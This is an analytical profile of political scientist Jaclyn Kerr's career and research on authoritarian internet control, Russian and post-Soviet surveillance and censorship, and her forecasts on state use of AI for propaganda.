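# Jaclyn Kerr's career and research, from Georgetown to Lawrence Livermore and National Defense University

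## The career in outline, and training up to 2016

Jaclyn A. Kerr is an American political scientist who studies how governments control the internet and how states use information and computer networks against one another. She studied mathematics and worked as a software engineer before earning a doctorate in government at Georgetown University. Since 2025 she has been a professor in the College of Information and Cyberspace at National Defense University (NDU), a US military university that teaches mid-career students from the armed forces and the government.

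Most of the cases in Kerr's work come from Russia and the other former Soviet states. Among the publications listed in her December 2020 CV, artificial intelligence does not appear until October 2019, in the title of a book to which she contributed a chapter on Russian digital control.

That CV is the best guide to the early dates. The fullest account of the years since 2020 is *Jaclyn A. Kerr*, a biography from CISAC, the Stanford research center where Kerr once held a fellowship.

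| Years | Post | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2003 | Young Leaders Fellow | St. Petersburg, Russia |
| 2004–2005 | Software development engineer | Symantec |
| 2006–2007 | Research development engineer | StreamSage, a Comcast subsidiary |
| 2006–2011 | Graduate teaching fellow | Georgetown, Department of Government |
| 2011 | Research associate | Harvard, Berkman Center for Internet and Society |
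| 2011–2012 | Research and teaching fellow | Georgetown's School of Foreign Service in Qatar |
| 2012 | Embassy Policy Specialist Fellow | US Embassy in Kazakhstan |
| 2013–2014 | Research fellow | New Economic School, Moscow |
| 2014–2015 | Cybersecurity predoctoral fellow | Stanford, CISAC |
| 2015–2016 | Predoctoral fellow | Harvard, Belfer Center |
| 2016–2019 | Postdoctoral research fellow | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, CGSR |
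| 2019–2020 | Science and technology policy fellow | US Department of State |
| 2020–2025 | Senior research fellow for defense and technology futures | NDU, INSS |
| 2025–present | Professor | NDU, College of Information and Cyberspace |

CISAC is Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. CGSR, the Center for Global Security Research, is a policy research center inside Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. A private company operates the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, as the laboratory notes on its page about Kerr. INSS, the Institute for National Strategic Studies, is a research arm of NDU. It publishes analysis for the armed forces and the Department of War. It also hosts foreign counterparts, and Work (2026) describes one such visit in *INSS hosts counterparts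 from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS)*.

Alongside these posts, Kerr was a cybersecurity fellow at New America, a Washington think tank, in 2018–2019, and in 2019 a senior adviser on the staff of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to recommend a national cyber strategy. She became a nonresident fellow at the Brookings Institution in 2020 and teaches at Georgetown as an adjunct professor. CISAC's *Achieving Cyber Risk Resilience*, which announces a cybersecurity policy report with a chapter by Kerr, still lists her as an affiliate. Her name also appears in *Visiting Research Fellow*, a staff list from NIDS in Tokyo, which NIDS (2026) describes as the Japanese defense ministry's core institution for research and education. Kerr's American biographies don't mention the Japanese fellowship.

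The sources also differ on Kerr's present job. Brookings and INSS's *Jaclyn Kerr* still list Kerr as a senior research fellow at NDU, but those pages are out of date. According to CISAC, Kerr held posts at INSS's Center for Strategic Research until 2024 and at its Center for Emerging Technology and Future Warfare until 2025. NIDS dates the professorship from 2025.

### Mathematics, Russia and software

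Kerr went to Stanford during the dot-com boom and chose mathematics as her first major, also studying some physics and computer science. She turned to Russian studies in her senior year. In an interview with CERES, Georgetown's center for Eurasian, Russian and East European studies, she said she spent part of that year living with a Russian host family, her first time outside the United States. After returning, she completed a second major in Slavic literature and languages, and she received her bachelor's degree in 2002.

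Kerr then spent a year in St. Petersburg on a fellowship from IREX, an American organization that runs international exchanges. She studied social science for one semester at the European University, a new private institution modeled on Western graduate schools, and for another at the old state university. The Russian state was then tightening its control of television and newspapers, but little was restricted online, and few officials seemed to mind. Journalists talked about the internet as the last space left for independent reporting. Kerr encountered this idea on her early visits, and it would matter to her later research.

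Kerr returned to Stanford with a fellowship for Russian language study and earned a master's degree in Russian, East European and Eurasian studies in 2004. She told CERES that she had no clear idea what people did with a background in mathematics and area studies. She went into software, first at the security company Symantec and then at StreamSage, which was owned by the cable company Comcast. She said the industry employed so many immigrants from Russia and Eastern Europe that the region was hard to forget.

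Kerr's CV lists two short engineering jobs, at Symantec in 2004–2005 and at StreamSage in 2006–2007, the second of which overlapped with her first year of graduate school. The jobs gave her a working knowledge of how people build software, which is unusual in a political scientist. Her published research from her doctoral years, however, is political science that compares governments and their policies, with no engineering contribution.

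### Georgetown and the choice of a subject

Kerr entered Georgetown's government department in 2006 and taught there for most of the next five years. "For a while, I left technology behind," she told CERES. During those years she studied civil society, social movements, political theory, and relations between state and society under authoritarian rule. She also studied research methods, including at a two-week institute on qualitative and mixed methods at Syracuse University in June 2010.

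Kerr returned to technology when she needed a dissertation topic. She chose to study how protest movements in undemocratic countries used the internet and how governments tried to control that use. She recalled that scholars of internet control were then writing mostly about China and the Middle East, and that very few were looking at Russia or other countries in the middle range, where there was little overt censorship.

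Political scientists call governments in that middle range hybrid regimes. *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma* (Kerr, 2014), a paper Kerr wrote during the doctorate, divides undemocratic governments into closed authoritarian regimes and hybrid regimes. A closed regime severely restricts the press, free expression and association, and leaves opponents no legal way to take power. A hybrid regime holds elections and allows some freedoms without being fully democratic. The boundary is loose, because Kerr's hybrid group includes "competitive authoritarian" governments, which hold contested but very unfair elections, and even some authoritarian ones that keep up the appearance of electoral democracy. A country can also move from one category to the other, and Kerr thought in 2014 that Russia's hardening internet policy accompanied a move toward closed authoritarianism.

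The paper uses a second pair of terms, which Kerr took from the political scientist Ronald Deibert, the researcher Rafal Rohozinski and their colleagues at the OpenNet Initiative, a project that tested which websites governments were blocking. First-generation controls are standing technical censorship: the state blocks a list of sites, or filters out pages and searches that contain forbidden words. Next-generation controls are harder to see. They include

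- vague laws that make people cautious about what they post;
- informal requests to internet companies to remove material, or arrangements that leave the policing to those companies;
- "just-in-time" blocking, which cuts off a site or service at a sensitive moment, such as an election or a protest, and then lifts the block;
- surveillance of particular people, sometimes with malicious software, and attacks by hackers who sympathize with the government.

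Paid or coordinated pro-government comment belongs with this second group too.

The distinction matters for politics because a government that wants to pass for a democracy has reason to prefer controls it can deny. It also matters for research, because researchers can use software to test whether a site loads in a given country, as the OpenNet Initiative did on a large scale, but not to detect a phone call from an official to an editor. Kerr therefore combined a statistical comparison of many countries with fieldwork in a few, and the fieldwork depended on getting positions abroad.

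### Qatar, Kazakhstan and Moscow

Kerr's first post abroad was a research and teaching fellowship at the Qatar campus of Georgetown's School of Foreign Service in 2011–2012. Its contribution to her dissertation is the hardest to trace. The fellowship came just after the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that made many governments nervous about social media, and her global comparisons include Middle Eastern states. But no publication or talk in her CV has Qatar or the Gulf in its title, and when she described her fieldwork to CERES, she named Russia and Kazakhstan. She probably spent the year in Qatar more on teaching and writing than on fieldwork.

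Kerr had more direct access in Kazakhstan. In 2012 she held an IREX fellowship that placed researchers in American embassies as policy specialists, and she spent the summer studying the internet's role in Kazakh politics. She presented the work to the embassy in Astana that August and published a short research brief in November. She later told CERES that one thing that caught her attention there was the use of trolls to manipulate online discussion of contentious issues. She heard repeated reports of people posting under false identities, some of them for pay, to harass activists and independent journalists or to sway public opinion. Some of the reports concerned Zhanaozen, an oil town where the authorities had violently put down a strike in December 2011.

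This was several years before the press began writing about the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that ran fake accounts during the 2016 American election. The observation was a good one to make so early, but the evidence for it is limited. Kerr was repeating what people had told her, and the account in the CERES interview dates from about ten years later. Her stay was also short, and officials and activists may speak guardedly to a researcher with an embassy affiliation.

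Kerr did her longest fieldwork in Moscow, where she spent 2013–2014 as a research fellow at the Center for the Study of New Media and Society, part of the New Economic School, while working on her dissertation. She interviewed people on both sides of the argument over internet control: digital rights advocates, activists who organized online, internet regulators, the people who ran Russia's national domain name system, and a deputy in the Duma, the lower house of parliament, who was helping to write the new laws. She also went to protest marches, civil society meetings, industry conventions, and conferences on internet governance.

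The range of those interviews is the main strength of the Moscow year. Activists can describe how a restriction affects them and regulators can explain what they intended, and the two accounts seldom match. Kerr said she was trying to follow events from the top down and the bottom up at once. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, midway through the fellowship, and the authorities blocked several leading news sites and blogs on a single day while Kerr was in the country. She could therefore watch people in the independent media react to new restrictions as they arrived, which a researcher working later from documents could not have done.

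It also means that the closest observations come from an unusual period and a particular part of Russian society. Kerr told CERES that most ordinary users hardly felt the restrictions of those years, while the activists and journalists she was meeting felt them sharply.

### The predoctoral fellowships at Stanford and Harvard

Kerr returned to the United States in 2014 with her fieldwork largely done and her dissertation unfinished. She spent the next two years at centers for international security, first as a cybersecurity fellow at CISAC (2014–2015) and then in the Cyber Security Project at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs (2015–2016). During her year at the Belfer Center, she was also a visiting scholar at the Davis Center for Russian and Eurasian Studies.

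Both fellowships were predoctoral, as New America's *Jaclyn Kerr*, the CV and the Livermore biography all specify. A predoctoral fellowship gives a student from another university a place to finish a dissertation, usually with a stipend and a seminar of colleagues. Brookings lists Kerr as a "cybersecurity fellow" at both centers, which a reader could mistake for a job after the PhD. In October 2014, Kerr presented the paper on the digital dictator's dilemma at Stanford. CISAC's announcement of the talk, *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma* (2014), introduced her as a Georgetown doctoral candidate. The dilemma is a government's choice between the political risk of an open internet and the economic and reputational damage of restricting it.

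These centers had recently started programs on conflict between states in cyberspace, while Kerr's project was about governments and their own citizens. At first she mostly presented that project to the new audience. Her CV lists talks on the digital dictator's dilemma from April 2013, when she lectured at YouTube's offices, to November 2015, when she gave a Belfer Center seminar. In June 2015 she and four co-authors also published an article on the future of global internet governance, and at Harvard she joined a working group on digital constitutionalism, the attempt to set out basic rights and limits on power for the internet.

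Kerr told CERES that her two years of fellowships had shaped her later interests. She came to think that a state's rules for its own internet and its use of cyberspace against other states depended on each other, and that it was a mistake to study them separately. Her CV partly supports this. By November 2016 she was giving talks titled "Authoritarian Soft Power?", with a subtitle that covered hacks, leaks and "information warfare" as well as internet controls. But the fellowships don't fully explain the change. Hackers had stolen and leaked the Democratic Party's emails that summer, and a specialist on the Russian internet would have had to think about information conflict that autumn anyway.

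Kerr received her doctorate from Georgetown in 2016 for a dissertation titled *Authoritarian Management of (Cyber-) Society*. She began her first postdoctoral post, at Livermore, the same year.

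## The doctoral research on why governments restrict the internet

In her dissertation, *Authoritarian Management of (Cyber-) Society: Internet Regulation and the New Political Protest Movements*, Kerr set out to explain why some undemocratic governments that look alike in other respects treat the internet very differently. China, Saudi Arabia and Iran had censored political material online for years, while Russia left most of the internet alone until 2012.

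Kerr worked on the problem in stages. In July 2013 she published a paper through the University of Strathclyde on the post-Soviet states, in which she asked why growing internet use had coincided with strong protest movements in some authoritarian countries but not in others. She argued that much of the difference came from the internet policies governments had chosen. In a paper she presented at Stanford in October 2014, she tried to explain the policies themselves, combining a theory, a statistical comparison and case studies. Her dissertation followed two years later, and its data and conclusions may differ from that paper's.

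### The digital dictator's dilemma

The paper describes both sides of the dilemma. An open internet lets people find out how many others share their grievances, organize a protest quickly, and reach an audience without going through state media. Restricting it can hold back local technology companies, deter foreign investors, and reduce support for the government at home and abroad.

Others had the idea before Kerr. In her 2023 CISAC essay, *Political and Economic Tradeoffs*, she dated the phrase to the late 2000s and early 2010s and cited the writers Ethan Zuckerman and Daniel Drezner. *Towards a Russian Internet?* (D'Ortona, Lehne and Zhuang, 2026) cites an older version by Christopher Kedzie, who wrote in 1997 that a country could hardly keep its economy open while shutting out democratic ideas.

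Kerr thought earlier writers had generalized too much about the dilemma. Some thought Singapore and China had shown that political control and economic growth were compatible, so other governments would follow them. Others expected the strictest policies to fail because of their drawbacks. In Kerr's view, the drawbacks of restriction vary from country to country and over time. China's market is so large that many foreign companies put up with censorship to stay in it, and a domestic service like Weibo can gain when the state blocks Twitter. A small country has less to offer foreign companies and fewer users to support services of its own. Kerr also suggested that Western governments might press Kazakhstan less about internet freedom while they needed its help to withdraw troops from the region. Restrictions can hurt the reputations of hybrid regimes, which want to pass for democracies, more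 than those of closed regimes.

The costs Kerr describes are economic and reputational. D'Ortona and colleagues write that heavy censorship also cuts rulers off from information about how their own officials perform. They cite research on China in which censors left much criticism of the government online and removed posts that might lead to collective action. In *Information, Security, and Authoritarian Stability*, Kerr (2018) later criticized the whole model for treating a government as a single decision maker with nearly perfect information.

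### Which governments should restrict most

To derive predictions from the dilemma, Kerr began with six domestic factors: regime type, internet penetration (the share of people online), the level of recent protest, whether the public regards restrictions as justified, their economic cost, and the state's technical ability to impose them. Giving each factor two values produces 64 combinations. Kerr cut the list to regime type, penetration and protest, reasoning that the other factors tend to vary with these three. For instance, a country with many internet users is usually richer and better able to build a filtering system.

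That leaves eight types of country. In an appendix, Kerr also considered whether a country's neighbors and peers restrict the internet and how vulnerable the country is to foreign pressure. The ranges below show how much these international factors change the predictions for each type.

| Regime | Internet penetration | Recent protest | Predicted likelihood of restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
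| Authoritarian | High | High | Medium to very high |
| Authoritarian | High | Low | Medium to high |
| Authoritarian | Low | High | Low to medium |
| Authoritarian | Low | Low | Very low to medium |
| Hybrid | High | High | Very low to medium |
| Hybrid | High | Low | Very low to medium |
| Hybrid | Low | High | Very low to low |
| Hybrid | Low | Low | Very low to low |

In a closed authoritarian state, an open internet is an exception to the usual rules, and it becomes more dangerous to the government as more people go online. A hybrid regime with many users faces some of the same pressure, but Kerr expected it to prefer next-generation controls. Hybrid regimes with few users were harder to predict because they have less reason to worry about the internet, but fewer people would notice if they restricted it.

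In the lower half of the table, the predictions for hybrid regimes are the same at every level of protest, although Kerr wrote in a note to the same table that protest makes every type of regime more likely to restrict the internet. She called the table a rough heuristic, and its five steps may be too coarse to show a small effect. But it doesn't capture her main example, Russia, a hybrid regime that cracked down after protests.

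Her hypotheses, slightly condensed, were these:

- Democracies restrict the internet least and closed authoritarian states most. Hybrid regimes vary widely but usually avoid the most extreme and visible methods.
- As internet use grows, democracies converge on openness and closed authoritarian states on heavier filtering.
- Governments tighten control when they face serious instability, especially from protest movements that organize online.
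- Countries with close geographic or cultural ties adopt similar policies, partly through policy diffusion, the spread of a policy from one state to others by learning or imitation.

Kerr left open which way hybrid regimes would go as more of their citizens came online.

### The comparison of 73 countries

For the statistics, Kerr used the OpenNet Initiative's filtering scores, which run from 0 to 4 and come from data collected between 2007 and 2011. She compared them with ratings from Freedom House, an American organization that scores civil liberties from 1 (freest) to 7 (most repressive). Both scores were available for 73 countries. She then fitted a straight line by ordinary least squares, the standard method for finding the line with the smallest total squared error:

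predicted filtering = −0.458 + 0.369 × civil liberties score

The line predicts filtering of about 2.1 at the most repressive score, 7, and −0.09, effectively zero, at the freest score, 1. If the two scores were unrelated, there would be less than one chance in a thousand of a slope this far from zero. But the line accounts for only about 30% of the variation in filtering (adjusted R²). Using Freedom House's political rights scores, or a combination of the two ratings, gave almost the same result.

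So repression offline is a poor guide to how much a particular country filters. The Gulf monarchies, Iran, Syria and the undemocratic states of East Asia were near the top of the filtering scale. Russia, Kazakhstan and most Arab states outside the Gulf filtered much less than their treatment of civil liberties would suggest. Kerr concluded that repression offline was necessary for heavy filtering but not sufficient. "Necessary" is a little strong, since Kuwait, which Freedom House rated "partly free", filtered about as heavily as its neighbors, and India, Indonesia and South Korea all filtered more than Russia.

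The dilemma suggests several possible reasons why some repressive countries fall well below the line. Some had few people online and little reason to act, some lacked the technical means, and others had more to lose in trade or reputation. Some also controlled the internet in ways the scores don't measure. OpenNet Initiative's *CIS Overview* describes the former Soviet states as driving the development of next-generation controls. A low filtering score there can't be read as a sign of freedom, because the government may have been using other methods.

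This is the most serious weakness in the statistics, because Kerr's most distinctive prediction is about the methods the data don't cover. She acknowledged the gap and said that no comparable worldwide data on those methods existed yet.

Kerr next divided the countries by Freedom House's overall categories and compared filtering with the percentage of people online.

| Category | Countries | Change in filtering score per percentage point online | Adjusted R² |
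|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 20 | −0.0156 | 0.35 |
| Partly free | 23 | +0.0096 (not significant) | −0.01 |
| Not free | 30 | +0.0276 | 0.11 |

A "free" country with 60% of its people online has a predicted filtering score about 0.6 lower than one with 20% online. Among "not free" countries, the predicted score is 1.1 higher at 60% than at 20%. Kerr expected this pattern, but she compared different countries at roughly one time and did not track filtering within each country as more people came online. Her regressions therefore can't show that growing internet use caused governments to filter more or less.

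The trend among "not free" countries is also fairly weak, and the Gulf monarchies may account for much of it. They are rich, have many internet users, and filter heavily. Kerr noted that conservative societies there might accept the blocking of pornography, which has little to do with the share of people online. She did not rerun the regression without the Gulf monarchies.

The absence of a trend among "partly free" countries is weak evidence about hybrid regimes. Most of these countries still had low internet penetration, and Kerr expected governments to diverge when penetration was high. As she acknowledged, "partly free" is also an imperfect substitute for her own category of hybrid regimes. Freedom House already rated Russia, her leading example of a hybrid regime, "not free", which put it in the authoritarian group.

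### Differences between regions

Kerr repeated the civil liberties regression for three regions, using only countries where more than 15% of people were online in 2010. The slope was 0.416 for nine former Soviet states, 0.580 for six East Asian states and 0.713 for thirteen states in the Middle East and North Africa. At a civil liberties score of 7, the predicted filtering scores are about 2.3, 3.3 and 3.5. Offline repression was therefore associated with less filtering in the former Soviet region than in the other two.

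The samples are very small, and the East Asian slope is not statistically significant. The former Soviet and Middle Eastern slopes differ by about 0.30, which is less than the standard error of that difference. Kerr said there were too few cases to prove a regional difference, but she took the results as support for her hypothesis about diffusion.

Neighboring countries may adopt similar policies because they copy one another or because they respond separately to similar conditions. Distinguishing between these explanations requires evidence that a particular law or technology moved between countries. The regressions contain no such evidence, but Kerr gave an example of how technology could spread. In 2005 the American company Narus agreed to license network inspection technology across the Middle East and North Africa through an Egyptian firm.

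### Protest and Russia's 2012 blacklist

Kerr had no worldwide data on protest and filtering over time, so she used individual cases to examine whether protest leads to restriction. Egypt, Libya and Syria shut down all or nearly all internet access during protest and conflict. Iran slowed its network and increased censorship after the disputed 2009 election. Uzbekistan blocked more sites after troops shot hundreds of protesters in Andijan in May 2005. During the unrest in Zhanaozen, Kazakhstan's government temporarily cut local internet and mobile networks, and it later prosecuted online outlets that had reported on the crackdown.

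In all of these cases, restriction followed protest. Kerr did not count protests that were not followed by restrictions, or restrictions that came without protest, so the cases can't show how common the pattern is. A further difficulty is that the influence may run in both directions, since Kerr argued in her 2013 paper that internet policy affects protest.

The Russian case is more detailed. Internet use there had grown quickly for years with few legal restrictions on content. In the winter of 2011–2012, large protests broke out against Vladimir Putin and the ruling party. By that time, 40% to 50% of Russians were online, Kerr told CERES. In July 2012 Putin signed a law creating a national blacklist of websites, and it took effect on November 1. Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, was to update the list daily, and internet providers had to block any listed site that had not been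 shut down.

The government's stated aim was to protect children from material about drugs, suicide and pedophilia. Within two weeks the authorities had banned more than 180 sites, including Lurkmore, a satirical encyclopedia with pages that mocked Putin. Parliament soon added categories that covered more political speech. By October 2014 the authorities had also blocked the blog of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and social media pages that supported Ukraine's new government.

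The timing fits Kerr's explanation well, since the growth of internet use alone had not produced a blacklist. But the Arab Spring had also alarmed the Russian government, and Putin had returned to the presidency in May 2012, so protest at home was not the only change. Kerr told CERES that officials' belief in the internet's role in the Arab uprisings may have mattered more than its actual role. *Digital Authoritarianism in the Making* (2025), a book on repression and resistance on the Russian internet, also dates the start of the crackdown to 2011–2012.

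Later events suggest that protest explains the beginning of Russian censorship better than its full extent. According to D'Ortona and colleagues, the 2012 system let each provider decide how to block a site, with uneven results. In 2018 Roskomnadzor tried to stop Russians from using the messaging app Telegram by blocking millions of Amazon and Google cloud addresses, but it failed. The main foreign social networks remained largely available until 2022, when Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter within weeks of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The sharpest increase therefore came with a war, which is not among the factors in Kerr's typology.

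Kerr kept the protest argument in the finished dissertation. Her 2018 article cites the dissertation for the finding that post-Soviet governments often tightened their policies in the months or year after mass protests.

### Later tests

Other researchers have tested parts of the argument statistically. Sebastian Hellmeier compared 34 autocracies in a study whose abstract Schneier (2017) reproduced in *Internet Filtering in Authoritarian Regimes*. Hellmeier found more filtering in monarchies and in countries with more social unrest, regime change in neighboring states, or less competition from opposition parties. The finding on unrest supports Kerr, and the one on monarchies is a reason to be careful with her result for internet penetration. But Hellmeier also used OpenNet scores, so the study shares the main limits of her data.

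Records of individual shutdowns are better suited to the question about protest because each event has a date. Philip Howard and co-authors had built an early database of 606 incidents in 99 countries since 1995 in which governments disconnected networks or blocked significant amounts of traffic. Kerr cited their work but did not use the incidents in her regressions.

Lavelle tested the connection between protest and shutdowns in *Communications Breakdowns*, a later master's thesis at the University of Georgia, using negative binomial models, a type of regression for counts of events, and found that large protests led hybrid regimes to shut down the internet. This is better evidence for Kerr's protest hypothesis than a set of chosen cases, and it counts against the rows of her table in which protest makes no difference to hybrid regimes. It also fits her suggestion that a large enough protest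 movement could push such a government to drop its subtler methods. But shutdowns are usually temporary, and Lavelle's result doesn't show whether protest also leads governments to adopt permanent controls like Russia's blacklist.

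## Research at Lawrence Livermore from 2016 to 2019

Kerr's doctoral research was about governments and their own citizens, while the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR) studies how conflicts between major powers start and escalate. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory, set up CGSR in 1996 to connect its scientists with outside experts. CGSR's subject had come to include computer networks, because an attack on a rival's networks could widen a conflict, and the rival might not know who was responsible or what they intended. Russia and China worried about political content as well as computers, and Kerr had spent years studying how the Russian government thought about both.

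According to CISAC, Kerr led the center's work on cybersecurity, cyber strategy and information conflict in her postdoctoral post. The CV hosted by Brookings says she ran the speaker series "Information Strategy and International Security" from 2016 to 2019 and organized two workshops. It doesn't link any publication to her fellowship at New America.

The first workshop, on February 27–28, 2018, drew more than 80 people from 10 countries, including military officers, laboratory scientists, academics and company staff. In *Cyberspace, Information Strategy and International Security*, Kerr, Loss and Genzoli (2018) wrote that it was CGSR's first workshop devoted to cybersecurity and internet governance, and that these groups often had little contact with one another. Their summary records the participants' views, not necessarily Kerr's.

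Much of the discussion was about whether deterrence, the basis of nuclear strategy, can work in cyberspace. Some participants doubted that it could work at lower levels of conflict, because rivals are constantly active in each other's networks. Others worried that a government might mistake spying for preparation to attack. More reassuringly, subjects in one set of experiments were reluctant to answer a cyberattack with other kinds of force, possibly because they feared losing control of escalation. Kerr and colleagues cautioned that people might behave differently in a real crisis.

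A separate panel discussed information warfare. The participants thought American definitions of cybersecurity covered the theft of emails but not a campaign that tries to change people's beliefs by using social media as its designers intended.

The second workshop, on "Strategic Competition in Cyberspace", took place on July 10–11, 2019, and Kerr published a summary with Alexander Campbell that September. The day before the workshop, she moderated a roundtable on cyber conflict, authoritarianism and emerging technologies, which covered both her earlier subject and the laboratory's concerns.

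### How controls spread among the former Soviet states

The statistical analysis in Kerr's doctoral research had not settled whether neighboring governments copied one another. She returned to the question in her 2018 article in the *International Journal of Communication*, *Information, Security, and Authoritarian Stability*, where she traced particular laws, technologies and doctrines from one former Soviet state to another.

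Kerr distinguished diffusion from coordination. In diffusion, governments decide separately, but one learns from another's policy, or another's choice makes the same policy easier or harder to adopt. In coordination, governments develop a policy together, or a powerful state pressures others into accepting it. Either process can lead several states to adopt similar policies within a short time. In her view, the best evidence of diffusion is a specific innovation that several states copied and that a researcher can trace from one state to the next.

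The first practice she examined was limited censorship combined with manipulated discussion. Governments in the region mostly avoided permanent, pervasive filtering and relied on the next-generation controls she had described in her doctoral work. During elections in Kyrgyzstan in 2005, Belarus in 2006 and Russia in 2011–2012, pro-government attackers flooded opposition and independent sites with traffic until they stopped working. Armenia acted more openly in 2008, when it declared a state of emergency after election protests and shut down many online resources. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Russia also passed laws requiring some websites to register as mass media, which made them subject to stricter rules.

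These similarities suggest that the tactics may have spread between countries, but Kerr did not trace any such spread. Flooding a website with traffic is a common form of attack, so governments facing contested elections could have adopted it independently.

Her evidence on surveillance is stronger. Russia intercepts communications through SORM, the System for Operative Investigative Activities. Internet providers must buy monitoring equipment, install it on their networks, and run cables from it to local offices of the FSB, the domestic security service. SORM is also a legal framework that authorizes the security services and other government bodies to intercept communications.

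Kerr traced the approach's spread partly to the breakup of the KGB, the Soviet security agency. Russia's FSB inherited only about a tenth of the KGB's research budget, so many KGB engineers moved to private companies but kept their old contacts. The KGB's branches in the other republics became national security agencies, and many continued to follow Moscow's lead in law and technology. Kerr counted at least nine states besides Russia that had adopted some part of the approach.

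| Country | What Kerr found | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Belarus | Presidential order in 2010; installation on the largest broadband network in 2012 | Digiton, a Russian company |
| Ukraine | Stricter requirements in 2010 for an existing system; new equipment in 2011 | Iskratel |
| Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan | The most advanced interception in Central Asia | Monitoring centers from the Israeli offices of NICE Systems and Verint |
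| Kyrgyzstan | A draft regulation in 2012 modeled on SORM | A parliamentary committee found Russian devices much cheaper than Verint's |
| Tajikistan | Interception of landlines and internet traffic | Not given |
| Turkmenistan | Extensive data collection through mobile phones | Not given |
| Azerbaijan | A failed attempt in the 2000s; officials visited providers and internet cafés instead | Not given |
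| Moldova | A police unit for computer crime, similar to Russia's | Not given |

The count of nine therefore includes very different cases. Moldova's police unit is much weaker evidence of Russian influence than the installation in Belarus, and Azerbaijan tried and failed to build a system. In Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, the legal model could have come from Russia, while much of the equipment came from elsewhere.

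The third practice was the adoption of "information security" in the Russian sense, which treats the content of information, as well as computer systems, as a matter of national security. Russia set out the idea in a doctrine in 2000. Belarus listed the internet as a possible threat to information security in 2001. Ukraine adopted its own doctrine in 2009, with a definition broad enough to cover harm from "untimely or unreliable information".

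Regional organizations then promoted the idea. In December 2010 the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance, announced that it would shut down 2,000 websites it considered dangerous. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, whose members included Russia and China, reached an information security agreement in 2009. Four of its members proposed an international code of conduct at the United Nations in 2011, but the proposal failed to win global support. All six members submitted a revised version in 2015.

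Kerr also gave an example of possible coercion. In September 2015, a month after Kyrgyzstan joined Russia's economic union, the head of a Russian state media group told Kyrgyz journalists that countries sometimes disappear and that theirs might too. This was a threat, but the article doesn't connect it with any change in Kyrgyz internet policy.

Diffusion and coordination are hard to separate here because the same governments share Soviet institutions, Russian suppliers and regional alliances. Kerr counted every former Soviet state outside the Baltics except Armenia and Georgia as adopting Russia's approach to surveillance. Yet Armenia belonged to the Russian-led alliance, while Ukraine and Moldova adopted parts of the approach from outside it. This suggests that formal coordination mattered less for SORM than the equipment market and older ties between security services.

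The findings also explain why Kerr criticized the digital dictator's dilemma for assuming a single, well-informed decision maker. She now thought the model left out the influence of other states and gave too little attention to the invention of new methods, since two governments may differ more in how they control the internet than in how much they control it. Security agencies, companies and pro-government activists may also develop a practice by imitation, without a central plan.

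Kerr kept the model, which she called a "useful fiction". Regime type and fear of instability could still predict whether a government would try to restrict the internet. They were less useful for predicting its methods, which depended at least as much on what it could afford, what was on the market, and what other governments had chosen. This account describes the region better but is harder to test, because almost any policy can have several foreign and domestic causes.

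### The Russian model

In December 2018, Kerr turned from the region to Russia, its most influential member, in a short laboratory report, *The Russian Model of Internet Control and Its Significance* (Kerr, 2018). The report discusses together methods of internet control that observers often treat separately.

Kerr wrote that the authorities used the 2012 blacklist sparingly, usually blocking selected examples instead of everything the law covered. Vague laws extended the effect of this selective blocking. A 2014 law let the authorities immediately block sites they considered an incitement to extremism or riots. Another law required bloggers with more than 3,000 daily readers to register and follow media rules. The authorities almost never enforced such laws systematically, but bloggers and companies had to consider the possibility of enforcement.

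Russia built the first SORM surveillance system after a 1995 law and extended it to internet traffic in 1998. In August 2014 the government ordered social media platforms to install SORM equipment, and a newer version, SORM-3, was to store all communications. Kerr noted that it was not always clear how much the authorities used the data or for what purposes.

The government could also pressure owners. Pavel Durov, who founded VKontakte, Russia's most popular social network, left the country in April 2014 after losing his post as chief executive and selling his shares. He said the dispute arose because he refused to hand over user data or block pages about Ukraine and Alexei Navalny's anti-corruption campaign. People close to the Kremlin ended up owning a majority of the company.

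Much of the remaining control came from mass-produced content. Pro-government bloggers, youth groups, paid commentators and automated accounts could promote a story or interrupt a critical discussion. Sometimes, as after the downing of flight MH17 over Ukraine, they offered many conflicting explanations so that people would doubt all of them. They could also fill a political hashtag with unrelated entertainment. Users could still find criticism of the government, but turning it into organized protest was harder.

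Kerr contrasted the Russian model with China's "Great Firewall", which relies on systematic technical censorship. A government needs money, technical skill and capable organizations to build such a system, and hybrid regimes also have their democratic image to protect. It is easier to prosecute a few people as examples under a vague law and pay others to comment online. Kerr therefore expected the Russian model to appeal to more countries, especially former Soviet states with similar laws and security agencies.

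Her evidence for this is good within the region but limited outside it. The report does not count the governments elsewhere that copied Russia, and some of the methods are too general to identify as Russian. Not every part of the model is cheap, because SORM is an expensive technical system even if the government makes providers pay for it.

Kerr warned that the model "should not be reified". It had developed through experiments and disagreements within the government, and some of its apparent restraint may have come from failure to build stronger censorship. The reason for that restraint affects her question of whether Russia would eventually become more like China. If Russia limited its blocking because it could not do more, better technology would remove that limit. Russia's heavier blocking since 2022 fits this explanation better than a lasting preference for subtle methods.

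She also argued that experience at home helped Russia conduct information operations abroad, where it used similar fake accounts, leaks and attacks on websites. But Kerr pointed out that Soviet military and intelligence services had a long tradition of deception abroad, so Russia may have learned some of these methods there first and then applied them at home.

### What the report predicts about AI

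The last three paragraphs are about artificial intelligence and large data sets. Kerr wrote that these could improve propaganda through more precise targeting, cheaper fake audio and video, better analysis of emotion, and chatbots that people might mistake for other people. The same advances could help a government find and remove forbidden material. Russia might have useful data for this work because of its data storage laws and SORM.

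Kerr thought Russia was more likely to use AI for persuasion than for universal censorship, as long as its existing approach continued to work. She expected it to use the same tools at home and abroad. According to the report's abstract, the future of the Russian model also depends partly on progress in AI and data analysis.

Kerr's forecast was reasonable, but she did not examine any Russian AI system or measure whether content production was changing public opinion, so the condition in her forecast is difficult to check. The discussion of AI extends her argument about Russian politics, and most of the report does not depend on it.

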